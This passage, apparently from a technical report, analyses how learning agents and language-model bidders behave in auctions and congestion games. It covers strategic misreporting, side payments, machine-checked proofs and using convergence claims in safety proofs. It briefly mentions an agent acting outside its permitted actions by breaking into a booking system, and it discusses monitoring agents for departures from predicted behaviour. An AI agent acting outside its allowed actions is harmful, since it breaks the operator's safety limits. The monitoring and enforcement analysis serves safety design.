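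5q + 3(1 − q) = 2q + 4(1 − q),

which gives q = ¼. The other agent is indifferent when top has probability ½. This is the only equilibrium of the game with the false payoffs, and it is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so the agents' average play approaches it. Owner 1's true payoff is then the average of 2.5 from top and 3.5 from bottom, which is 3. A larger lie brings it closer to 3.5.

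The lie works because the other agent adapts to it. Owner 1's lie leads its own agent to play top half the time, which makes right more attractive to the other agent, and owner 1 prefers right whichever row its agent plays. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that some lie is profitable in any dominance-solvable two-player game where an owner could gain by committing to an action first and letting the other respond, provided the owner is free to enter a wide enough range of payoffs.

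The lie also undoes the convergence that the operator designed. Play would settle at a single pure outcome under the true payoffs, but under the false ones best responses cycle as in matching pennies, and only the averages are sure to converge.

At the dock with the quadratic charge at k = 2, a simple lie changes where the fleets settle but doesn't stop them from settling. Suppose owner 1 tells its agent that traffic earns 1.5 per unit instead of 1. The agents then settle at (0.5, 0), where owner 1 earns 0.125 instead of 0.06. If both owners lie, there is an equilibrium in which each claims about 1.36 per unit. Each fleet then sends 0.27 and earns only 0.012. Kolumbus and Nisan find a similar pattern for two firms in the Cournot model. In their example, each firm earns 1/36 if both are truthful. A firm that alone understates its costs earns 1/32, but if both do so, each earns 1/50.

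The dock also has an equilibrium in which owner 1 claims 1.5, owner 2 is truthful, and fleet 2 stays out. The game between the owners has several equilibria, although the interface game has only one. For safety, the operator can check every claim an owner might plausibly make. False revenue figures don't affect how the slopes change with traffic, so the game remains strongly monotone and contractive. The settled total exceeds 1.2 only if the owners' claims average more than 3 per unit. The operator would have to repeat this check for lies about delays or rising costs, which do affect the slopes.

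In second-price auctions, false values can also send the dock to the wrong fleet. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate multiplicative-weights agents for two owners with values of 0.4 and 0.5. The owner with the lower value loses if it is truthful. If it claims a value of 1, its agent wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, and the owner profits. First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, remove this incentive when the agents are mean-based, a broad class of learners. Such agents can settle only where the higher-value bidder wins at about the second-highest value, so owners do best to be truthful. A randomised truthful auction has the same effect if agents learn to bid the values their owners enter.

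The first-price remedy doesn't work in every auction. Kolumbus and Nisan also consider a first-price auction in which two bidders with equal values compete for two slots, one worth twice as much as the other. The auctioneer receives 31% of the total value when the owners are truthful, but 11% when they choose their claims strategically.

### Payments between neighbours

An owner can also influence a rival's agent by paying it. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each owner decide in advance what its agent will pay the others after each combination of actions. They prove that if the two highest values differ, a second-price auction without such payments is unstable for any no-regret agents, because at least one owner gains by starting to pay.

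Suppose fleet 1 values exclusive use of the dock at 0.5 and fleet 2 values it at 0.4. With truthful bids, fleet 1 wins, pays 0.4 and keeps 0.1. Now fleet 1's agent offers fleet 2 a payment of 0.01 whenever fleet 1 bids 0.5 and fleet 2 bids 0. Fleet 2 can't profitably beat a bid of 0.5, so its best response is to bid 0 and take the money. Fleet 1 then keeps 0.49, and the operator receives nothing.

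Once fleet 2 bids 0, fleet 1's agent wins with any positive bid, so it may drift to low bids that fleet 2 could beat. Fleet 1's owner prevents this by also promising fleet 2 a large sum whenever fleet 1's agent bids anything other than 0.5. This makes 0.5 strictly dominant for the agent, so it learns to bid that amount. Monderer and Tennenholtz's operator used the same kind of promise to choose an outcome, whereas here a neighbour uses it to take the operator's revenue.

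First-price auctions are also unstable if the agents are mean-based, but the auctioneer still earns some revenue. With values of 1 and 0.5, the higher-value owner does best to pay its rival 0.25 each time the rival bids 0. According to Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas, the owners then earn about 0.56 and 0.25, compared with 0.5 and 0 without payments. The auctioneer's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.10.

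Some payments neither harm the operator nor threaten safety. At the dock with k = 2, fleet 1 could pay 0.07 to fleet 2 for sending nothing. Fleet 1 would then send 1/3 and keep about 0.097, so both fleets would earn more than their usual 0.06, and total traffic would fall from 0.4 to 1/3. But an outsider who profits from disruption could pay a fleet to send more. If the uncharged dock has settled at (1, 0), a payment of about 0.22 is enough to make fleet 2 send slightly more than 0.2, and the total would exceed 1.2 until fleet 1 cut back.

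An operator usually can't see such payments, so it does better to leave the fleets little to gain from them. At the dock, for example, the two fleets together earn ½ at the target. Under the promised payments, if both stay away and share the operator's money, they get only the bonus b more than that, and the operator can make b very small. Ethereum similarly protects its base fee by destroying the money instead of giving it to block producers, who could otherwise secretly refund it to favoured users.

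These remedies deal with agents that respond to payoffs within the rules. No theorem about the interface game covers an agent that acts outside the modelled action set, for example by breaking into the booking system.

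## How people, learning algorithms and language models behave in these games

The convergence theorems assume that agents best-respond, keep their regret low or abandon inferior actions. People, learning algorithms and language models depart from these assumptions in different ways, so a design that gets one kind of neighbour to settle may fail with another.

### People and stable mechanisms

Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, compared five mechanisms by which a group can choose and pay for a shared good. Each of twenty groups of five students used one mechanism for 50 rounds. The students knew their own value for the good but not the others', and an on-screen calculator showed what they would earn from any combination of choices.

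| Mechanism | What each person pays | Prediction for best responders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | for their own contribution | four of five people give nothing | play converged, with too little of the good |
| Proportional tax | an equal share of the cost | an equilibrium at the edge of the permitted range | no steady convergence, too much of the good |
| Groves-Ledyard | an equal share, plus a penalty for differing from the others' average request | convergence to the efficient amount | play converged, with high efficiency |
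| Walker | a price that depends on two other people's requests | no convergence | no convergence, with low efficiency |
| VCG | the harm their report causes the others | many false reports do as well as the truth | 54% of reports truthful, highest efficiency |

Best responses to the others' average choice over the last five rounds matched the students' choices most closely. Best responses to the last round alone fitted noticeably worse. In the two mechanisms where play did not converge, the five-round rule also usually predicted choices better than the Nash equilibrium did.

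Healy and Mathevet's theorem on contractive games covers learners of this kind, and the results agree with it. In the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, Healy set the penalty for disagreement high enough for both contraction and supermodularity, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang had already found that the Groves-Ledyard mechanism was much more efficient than Walker's, apparently because play under Walker's was unstable.

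In theory, Walker's mechanism is the more attractive of the two, because its equilibrium leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without the shared good. But if everyone raises their request by one unit, each person's best response falls by four. In 38 of the 50 rounds, average efficiency was not significantly above the 71% the students would have had by producing nothing.

People who respond to an average of past rounds can settle more easily than agents who respond only to the last round. Ten fleets that best-respond together to the last round need a charge of k above 17 at the dock to settle. If they respond to the average of the last five rounds, they settle near the equilibrium for k above 2.6. Averaging spreads each correction over several rounds, so the fleets can still settle when their reaction is up to five times as large as the error they share. Averaging doesn't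 work in every game. Healy notes that Walker's mechanism stays unstable even when players respond to averages of up to ten rounds.

Even in the stable mechanisms, people came close to equilibrium but didn't stay exactly on it. Only one of the 20 groups repeated the same combination of choices throughout the last ten rounds.

### Ties in the laboratory

In the VCG mechanism, each student reported two numbers that described how their value for the good changed with its quantity. Telling the truth was a weakly dominant strategy, but whatever the others reported, a whole line of false pairs gave the same quantity and payoff as the truth. In 200 rounds, no group had all five members tell the truth in the same round. Half of the false reports lay within 1.3 degrees of this line of best responses, so many of the students who didn't tell the truth earned about as much as if they had.

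The mechanism was efficient anyway. If everyone's report is a best response to the others' reports, the group gets the efficient quantity even if all the reports are false. Healy warns that the ranking may depend on the preferences used in the experiment. Under those preferences, VCG's payments to outsiders wasted less than 1% of the possible value.

Results were worse when ties mattered more. Healy reviews an experiment by Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac in which people reported their value for a yes-or-no project under VCG. 10% of reports were truthful, and 13 of the 20 participants never reported their true value. Kawagoe and Mori raised the share of truthful reports to 47% by giving people a table of payoffs.

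Timothy Cason tested secure implementation with Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, who had developed the theory. In a yes-or-no project with two people, only half of the pairs played the dominant strategies. When the pair chose a quantity and each person reported a single number, telling the truth was strictly dominant, as in the dock's opening hour example, and 81% reported truthfully. People also learn to play strictly dominant strategies well in the voluntary contribution mechanism, even where doing so hurts the group. For the four students whose strictly dominant strategy was to give nothing, average contributions after the fifth round were statistically indistinguishable from zero in 165 of 180 comparisons.

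People persistently overbid in sealed second-price auctions. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were at it and 6% were below. Experience does little to correct a small overbid because it rarely loses money. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, bidding 0.05 too much causes a loss in one round in twenty and costs an average of 0.00125 per round.

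### Learning algorithms

Which auction works better for software depends on how the software learns. Kolumbus and Nisan found that multiplicative-weights agents brought revenue in a second-price auction well below what truthful bidding would produce, while the bids of mean-based agents in a first-price auction can settle only near the second-highest value. In 2022, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz reported almost the opposite for Q-learning agents with equal values, which bid competitively in second-price auctions but settled on low bids in first-price auctions.

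Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids in first-price auctions to how easily both agents return to them after one tries something else. Returning is easy because an agent does best by outbidding its rival by a single bid step. When the auctioneer told the agents the lowest bid that would have won, bidding became more competitive. An operator that knows only that its neighbours use "learning software" therefore can't tell which payment rule to choose, though it may be able to make bidding more competitive by publishing more information.

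Some developers avoid the problem by fixing the bidding rule. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, study language-model agents that buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it on. A small neural network bids for each agent. In first-price auctions the networks learn how far to bid below value, but in the second-price formats Gemp and colleagues set each bid equal to the network's estimate of value. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether learners would find truthful bidding themselves.

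Networks are trained for this job partly because ordinary language models are bad at judging their own costs and chances of success. Even under a truthful mechanism, a fleet that honestly reports a mistaken value can win the dock when another fleet should have it.

### Language models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had three copies of the same model bid against one another in single auctions. They measured how far a model's bids were, on average, from the bids theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. The figures for people were reconstructed from published statistics.

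| Bidder | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

First-price auctions were harder for the three larger models without extended reasoning, as they are for people, but the models made different mistakes. In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while 81% of GPT-4o's clearly wrong bids were too low. An operator therefore can't use the results for people to predict revenue when the bidders are models.

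GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was almost exact in the simpler auctions. But it made errors of 30% in first-price auctions and 15% in second-price auctions when the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of its value.

Repetition didn't improve the bidding. When Shah and colleagues showed models the results of earlier sealed-bid auctions, they found no meaningful learning.

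The models did respond to rules about timing. In an online auction where bidders could raise their maximum bids over ten periods, the winner made its decisive bid in the last period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, this happened in only 2 of 30. Late bidding differed in the same way between eBay, which had a fixed closing time, and early Amazon auctions, which extended theirs.

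### Clocks, explanations and prompts

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether a simpler interface helps language models. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, older and weaker models chosen because they understood the tasks but still made enough mistakes to study. Three bidders with values between $0 and $49 either submitted sealed bids in a second-price auction or decided at each step of a rising price whether to stay in.

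| Model | Average sealed bid, relative to value | Average clock exit, relative to value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The models' improvement under the clock fits Li's theory, since the clock is obviously strategy-proof and the sealed bid isn't, but the clock changes several things at once. In experiments with people, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that seeing the clock and learning when others dropped out both improved bidding, while bidding step by step had no significant effect of its own. Zhu and colleagues didn't tell the models when rivals left, so that information can't explain the models' improvement.

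They also kept the sealed bids and changed only the accompanying text. They adapted the same texts for models that acted as students and ranked four schools under deferred acceptance, where honest ranking is a dominant strategy. The matching error is the share of school pairs that a model ranked in the wrong order.

| Added text | Average distance of bid from value | Matching error |
|---|---|---|
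| None | about $3.20 | 4.2% |
| A plain statement of why truth is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| A description of each possible outcome | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| "What do you expect the other players to do?" | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| A question about what the others expect you to do | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| A prompt to plan for one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |

According to the statement for the auction, a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay. According to the one for matching, a rejection only sends your application to the next school. Both give the model the reason why truthful reporting is the dominant strategy, so it doesn't have to work that out. The questions about opponents drew attention to behaviour that shouldn't affect a bid, and the models responded by bidding further from their values. One prompt about opponents did help, but it described how rational bidders would behave instead of asking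 the models to guess.

The auction results are less certain than they appear in the table. The effects of the two helpful texts were significant in the main statistical test, but narrowly missed significance after a correction for all twenty texts in the study. They were also not significant in a stricter check that treats the four models as only four observations. The result for the second question about opponents was not significant after that correction for twenty texts either.

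In a sequential version of the matching procedure, each student says whether a particular school is its favourite among those remaining. Answering truthfully is an obviously dominant strategy, yet Claude made errors in 16 of 194 decisions and Gemma in 3 of 210. Gemini and GPT-4o made none. These error rates are for single answers, so they aren't comparable with error rates for full rankings.

A small change of wording can also reduce one model's errors and increase another's. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid as an automatic exit price on an imaginary clock, GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

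### What a stated plan reveals

The models in Zhu and colleagues' auctions wrote a short plan before each bid. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o seems to have applied this habit regardless of the payment rule, since it stated the plan in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of auctions where the winner pays the third-highest bid.

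If a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Plans are therefore good evidence of the next bid, but poor evidence of whether a model understands the rules or whether a change to the interface has worked. The plain statement of why truthful bidding is safe brought bids much closer to value, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated the reason. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43%, but bids hardly changed. An operator who tests a fleet's software should therefore score its bids and ignore how well it explains the auction.

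### More capable models

Zhu and colleagues ran some of the auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' average error under the standard rules was only 3 cents, so the helpful texts could reduce it only slightly.

Yet some models bid less truthfully when the same second-price rule was described as a "price to win" that depends on the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5 had been exactly truthful, but under this description its bids were $8.70 away from its values on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which with three bidders is to bid two thirds of one's value, even though the auction was second-price.

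A bidder that makes this mistake against truthful rivals loses about a quarter of its expected profit. If all three bidders make it, the right bidder still wins but the price falls by a third, so an operator who checked only who won would not notice the problem. Neither auction study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may not have this weakness.

GPT-5-mini failed differently in Shah and colleagues' clock auctions. It produced the dominant strategy immediately but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so they could not record any bids from it. A clock auction therefore helps only if the bidding software completes the procedure.

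### Recognising a dominant strategy and learning one

Working out from the rules that truthful bidding is the dominant strategy seems to be a different ability from learning over many rounds that it earns more. GPT-5-mini bids truthfully in its first auction. Multiplicative weights can't read the rules, and it stalls in second-price auctions. GPT-4o misjudged the rules and did not correct its bidding after seeing past results.

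Software that learns from payoffs and language models that reason from text need different designs. The software needs strict differences between actions, such as those that occasional staircase auctions create, and a clearer explanation does not help it. A language model needs clear rules, and it may be too slow to learn by trial and error. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites about 0.75 seconds for one language-model prediction of a travel choice. At that speed, the 7.7 million random bids in Feng and colleagues' bound would take about 67 days.

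### Language models in a potential game

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes for 40 rounds, following an earlier experiment with people. The first network had two routes. Each cost a driver 210 plus 10 for every driver on it, so an even split was an equilibrium.

Each route carried roughly nine drivers when averaged over all rounds, but this average doesn't show how crowded one route could be in a single round. When the agents saw a full transcript of past rounds, the emptier route typically held only about 15% of the drivers. When they saw a summary instead, it held about 40%, and the agents switched routes less often.

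The game has a potential function, but drivers can overshoot if they all respond at once, as the fleets did at the uncharged dock. If 13 drivers are on one route and 5 on the other, the emptier route is the best response for all 18, so all 18 end up on it if they respond together.

The second network added a link that let drivers replace a fixed cost of 210 with a congestion cost of at most 180. Taking the link was therefore strictly dominant, although each driver paid 360 if everyone took it, compared with 300 in the network without it.

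| Drivers | Average number on the dominant route, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a full transcript, payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, with a summary, payoffs and everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o, with a summary, regret and only its own choices | 17.7 |
| Multiplicative weights | 13.9 |
| People | 14.8 |

The regret figure showed each agent how much it would have gained that round on its best route, so the agent didn't have to calculate this itself. An operator could publish the same figure for each fleet, though the fleet's vendor would still decide how much of the history goes into the prompt. Information about rivals needs more care because it made GPT-4o less steady, although it can speed up algorithms in zero-sum games.

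Games whose equilibrium requires randomising are harder still for language models that rely on prompts alone. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* cites two studies in which models played rock, paper and scissors in unequal proportions. An operator can draw the joint action itself, as Zhang and colleagues' mediator does, so that the models don't have to randomise.

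Language models did not play a monotone or contractive game in any of these experiments, so there is no direct evidence that a quadratic charge would make language-model fleets at the dock settle. The results are still a reason to try one, because GPT-4o's crowding in the two-route network looks like the overreaction that a strong enough charge removes.

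## Using convergence as an assumption in a safety proof

Suppose the operator sets the quadratic charge at k = 2 and wants the dock's safety proof to rely on it. The operator can replace the proof's assumption about total traffic with a claim about the fleets:

If every neighbour learns by a rule in class L and has payoffs in set U, then from round T onward every action is within distance r of x*.

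The safety proof then has to cover every combination of actions within r of x*. At the dock, let L contain fleets that always send traffic within 0.05 of their best response to the rival's last traffic, and let U contain only the usual payoff formula. After three rounds from any start, each fleet's traffic stays within 0.35 of its equilibrium value of 0.2, so total traffic is at most 1.1.

| Part of the claim | At the dock | What establishes it |
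|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | permitted traffic and the charge | the operator's own software and records |
| U | revenue, running costs and delay costs | evidence about the fleets' businesses |
| L | responses within 0.05 of the best | inspection or testing of the fleets' software |
| x*, r and T | 0.2 each, 0.35 and three rounds | a mathematical proof |
| Safety near x* | total traffic of at most 1.1 | the dock's original proof |

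The evidence for U and L can go out of date. A fleet can be taken out of L overnight by a vendor's update, a planner that looks ahead, a side payment or a false goal from the fleet's owner. The original assumption was also easier to check, because the dock's counter can measure total traffic every round but gives no information about a fleet's software or accounts.

Many learners don't fit this form of claim. A charge with k above 3 keeps no-regret fleets near equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds, but it gives no round after which they stay there. If noise has no upper limit, learners with fixed steps keep leaving the equilibrium, so no T works for them either. The operator can then bound only how long they take to arrive and how often they are away. For a simple strongly monotone game in continuous time, Lotidis and colleagues bound the expected time to get from distance D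 to within r of equilibrium by

½(D² − r²)/(r² − σ²),

where σ is the strength of the noise and lies below r. With D = 1, r = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 16 units of time, compared with 1.6 without noise. A proof whose assumption must hold in every round can't use such a result, although an estimate of risk can.

### Checking the structure of the game

In a finite game, a computer can test whether an action is strictly dominant by comparing it with every alternative for each combination of actions the rivals might take. If the dock takes bookings in steps of 0.05, each fleet has 21 traffic levels, and with two fleets the test takes 420 comparisons per fleet. With ten fleets, it takes about 16 trillion per fleet. But rivals affect a fleet's payoff only through their total traffic, which has 181 possible values, so 3,620 comparisons per fleet are enough.

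Simplifications like this can make verification much easier. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes how Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos checked the second-price auction with SPIN, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for violations. After two simplifications, they could verify in a quarter of a second that truthful bidding is dominant for any number of bidders.

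Rounding errors can spoil comparisons between nearly equal payoffs. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of a competitive card game, avoids them by using exact fractions. A Python program proposes equilibria, and the proof assistant Lean tests each one against every alternative, so the result doesn't depend on the Python program being correct. Lean normally re-checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel, but the largest calculations here also rely on compiled code, which users have to trust as well.

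If traffic is continuous, the operator needs an algebraic proof. At k = 2, a fleet that sends x instead of 1/3, when its rival sends y, loses

(3/2)(x − 1/3)² + 2y(x − 1/3).

Neither term is negative when x is above 1/3, and the first is positive, so 1/3 strictly dominates every higher level.

To confirm that a potential exists, the operator can check that the gains to whoever moves at each step sum to zero around every four-step cycle. The 21-level dock has 44,100 such cycles, but checking the 400 between adjacent levels is enough, because the sum around a larger cycle equals the total of the sums around the small cycles inside it.

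Strong monotonicity requires a bound on eigenvalues that holds for every payoff in U. Suppose the operator knows only that each fleet's delay coefficient, the 2 in 2·x1·x2, lies between 1.5 and 2.5. At k = 2, the symmetric part of the Jacobian has −3 on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries between −2.5 and −1.5, so its largest eigenvalue is at most −0.5, whatever the true coefficients are. If the entries also change with traffic, the operator needs bounds on them over the whole range of traffic.

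### Machine-checked proofs

Researchers began machine-checking auctions by verifying their basic properties. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a VCG auction for combinations of goods is well defined and then generates a working program from the verified definition. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* that this work covered properties such as non-negative prices but not incentives.

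Barthe and colleagues gave the first machine-checked proof that VCG is truthful. They compared two runs of a program that calculates one agent's payoff. The agent reports its true value in the first run and may report anything in the second, and the proof shows that the first payoff is at least as high. They also verified a much more complicated mechanism, in which reporting truthfully is each agent's best choice on average.

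People often distrust truthful mechanisms. In a system that matched Israeli psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants clearly misrepresented their preferences although honesty was a dominant strategy. One proposal is to give participants the finished proof, which they can check automatically without understanding it. A fleet's vendor, for example, could run the checker before deciding how to bid.

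Machine-checked game theory has grown quickly in 2026, with AI writing much of the code. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library with more than 1,300 theorems. It includes definitions of dominance, best responses and potential games, and proofs about VCG, the second-price auction and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a separate library of the same name, in which AI agents have fully formalised 20 research papers in almost a million lines of Lean. Formalising the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones cost about $16,000 at list prices.

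Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Garg reports that most errors occur in translating the intended claim into a formal statement. For example, the statement may assume something that the proof was supposed to show. Language models do most of the checking in Garg's library, and people have checked only a few of the translations, whereas experts vet the statements in the library of Bei and colleagues. An operator could easily write a formal statement that covers only fleets moving one at a time, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it even though the proof doesn't cover fleets moving together.

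Researchers have formalised the structure of games more fully than how players learn. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium, but not that players reach one. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) machine-checks its theorems about an auction's potentials but cites other work for the convergence of gradient descent. One of the unfinished papers in Garg's library still needs a formal proof that a noisy gradient method converges. Convergence by contraction is easier to formalise, because Lean's main mathematical library already contains Banach's fixed-point theorem.

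*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends machine-checking to programs that can read each other's source code. A fleet that can read its rival's program could choose its traffic based on that program as well as the rival's past traffic, so it would fall outside most definitions of L.

### Errors in the neighbours' responses

In a contractive game, small errors remain small. Suppose best responses shrink distances by a factor q, and each agent's actual response is within e of its best response. If all actions are within d of equilibrium in one round, they are within q·d + e in the next. Old errors fade while new ones arrive, so the total approaches at most

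e + q·e + q²·e + … = e/(1 − q).

At k = 2, q is 2/3, so each fleet ends up within 3e of 0.2. Total traffic in the long run is at most 0.4 + 6e, which is below 1.2 if e is below 0.133. The worst errors alternate, with both fleets sending too much in one round and too little in the next. If both always send e too much, they settle only 0.6e above equilibrium, because each partly corrects for the other's excess.

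The operator can use the same allowance to cover mistakes about payoffs. If a delay coefficient is somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 instead of exactly 2, a fleet's true best response differs from the predicted one by at most a sixth of its rival's traffic. Exact best responses never exceed 1/3, so this error is at most about 0.056. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 adds up to 0.025, which leaves about 0.05 for software faults. Those faults can push a rival's traffic slightly above 1/3, so the exact remainder is slightly smaller.

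A higher charge increases the allowance. At k = 4, q falls to 0.4 and the fleets can make errors of up to 0.274, while the dock's total value falls only slightly.

For safety alone, the operator can get a better bound from dominance. At k = 2, no best response exceeds 1/3, so total traffic is at most 2/3 + 2e after one round of responses. Errors of up to 0.266 are then safe, twice what the contraction argument allows, and the fleets don't have to settle.

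### Games close to a potential game

If the operator measures payoffs instead of setting them, the gains around a cycle will almost never sum to exactly zero. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) shows how much of the convergence guarantee still holds. It compares the game with a nearby potential game and defines δ as the largest difference between the two games in what a player gains from a single change of action. Fast convex optimisation methods can find the potential game with the smallest δ.

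Suppose agents move one at a time in random order, and each makes an improving move or a best response. Candogan and colleagues prove that play eventually stays among joint actions where no agent can gain more than δ·h by moving alone, where h is the number of joint actions. If play never stops, it must keep going around cycles of improving moves. Gains around a cycle sum to zero in the potential game, so in the real game they sum to at most δ times the number of moves. A cycle has at most h moves and none of them loses anything, so no single move can gain more than δ·h.

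This bound can be too weak to use. Suppose fleet 1 loses 2.1·x1·x2 to delays and fleet 2 loses 1.9·x1·x2, which gives a δ of 0.05. If each fleet can send only 0 or 1, there are four joint actions, and no fleet can gain more than 0.2 once play has reached the guaranteed set. With 21 traffic levels per fleet, h is 441 and the bound is about 22, although the fleets' payoffs at the uncharged dock vary by only about 2. Rescaling the payoffs solves the problem in this example, because the rescaled game has an exact potential. The imbalance barely affects the contraction argument, since it only raises q from 2/3 to 0.7 at k = 2.

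A safety proof can't assume that a game converges just because it is close to another game that does. Candogan and colleagues give a game with two actions per player in which improving moves lead to the only equilibrium. Changing one payoff from slightly positive to slightly negative makes play cycle through all four joint actions forever. The gains around that cycle sum to about 4, so δ is about 1 and neither version is close to a potential game.

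### The rounds before convergence

A claim that begins at round T does not cover the earlier rounds. Two fleets that start at (1, 1) break the dock's assumption at once, however quickly they would have settled. The operator can cover these rounds with the cap of 0.6 per fleet.

That cap lowers the value of exclusive use at the uncharged dock from 0.5 to 0.42, but with the quadratic charge at k = 2 it restricts the fleets only at the start or when they make large errors. The charge already reduces value by more than the cap would.

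Unequal caps can avoid both losses. Suppose the operator removes the charge and caps fleet 1 at 1 and fleet 2 at 0.2. The total still can't exceed 1.2. Since fleet 2 sends at most 0.2, fleet 1 always does better by sending 0.6 than by sending less. Fleet 2 then does best by sending nothing, after which fleet 1 does best by sending 1. The game is dominance-solvable, and best-responding fleets that start within their caps settle in three rounds with a total value of 0.5. The operator must decide which fleet gets the larger cap, but it can swap the caps every few hundred rounds.

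### Enforced limits or convergence

These examples suggest relying on enforced limits for safety and on convergence only for good performance. If the claims about L or U turn out to be false, the operator then loses money or traffic, but the dock stays safe. The safety proof holds for any behaviour within the limits, including collusion and planning ahead, and does not depend on an estimate of T.

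However, limits reduce each fleet's earnings more as the number of neighbours grows. Ten fleets with equal caps may send only 0.12 each, so a fleet that has the dock to itself earns about 0.113 instead of 0.5. The operator could instead close the gate once total traffic reaches 1.2, but this changes the payoffs, so a convergence proof for the old ones wouldn't apply. Fleets might race to arrive first, and trucks turned away may create a hazard outside the gate, which the dock's proof doesn't cover.

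Some limits are impossible to enforce. An operator can turn away a truck, but a substation may be unable to prevent a sudden fall in its customers' demand. When the operator can't control a quantity that matters for safety, it has to rely on some claim about behaviour, and a convergence theorem at least makes that claim precise enough to test. The operator should still enforce a limit wherever it reasonably can, because the evidence for L will rarely be as strong as the evidence that a gate works.

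### Noisy learners that avoid the worst outcomes

Designers who write the agents' software can also limit what the agents try. In *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, Singh and Brown (2026) study two agents that take turns in random order. Each picks at random from the actions whose payoff is within β of its best response. The agents can therefore make small mistakes, which may let them leave a poor equilibrium, but never large ones.

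The theorems cover agents that receive their marginal contribution to a shared objective whose best value is scaled to 1. The objective must be *submodular*, meaning that a contribution adds less when others have already contributed more. Once the agents reach a set of joint actions that they never leave, the objective stays at or above ½ − 3β/2 if the set contains the best joint action. Otherwise, it stays above ½ − β/2, and the set includes a joint action worth more than ½ + β.

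Singh and Brown call these lower bounds safety guarantees, but the bounds only set a minimum on the value the agents produce, and a valuable outcome may still break a physical limit. More noise also weakens the bounds. In one of their examples, a β of 0.1 lets the agents escape an equilibrium worth 0.51 and settle at the best outcome, while a larger β makes them wander among worse outcomes. Singh and Brown have no comparable result for three or more agents.

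Ruling out large mistakes could nevertheless help a safety proof. Under log-linear learning, two fleets that can each send 0 or 1 will sometimes send (1, 1). At the uncharged dock, a fleet loses 1.5 by switching from 0 to 1 when its rival sends 1. Singh and Brown's rule with β below 1.5 rules out that switch, so fleets that start anywhere else never reach (1, 1). This follows from the dock's payoffs whether or not the objective is submodular, but both fleets would have to run the rule and move one at a time.

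### Monitoring for departures

An operator that relies on convergence should watch for signs that convergence has failed. After round T, any action farther than r from x* shows that some part of the claim is false. The operator can also compare each fleet's traffic with its predicted best response. If the errors exceeded 0.133 at k = 2, the operator could no longer rely on the contraction argument to show that the dock is safe, even if traffic were still safe.

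A warning is useful only if it comes early enough. Without a limit on changes, two fleets can each raise their traffic from 0.2 to 1 in a single round. Suppose the operator again lets each fleet change its traffic by at most 0.05 per round, and sounds an alarm when the total exceeds 0.8. The total is then at most 0.9 when the alarm sounds and can't exceed 1.2 in the next three rounds, which gives the operator time to impose caps.

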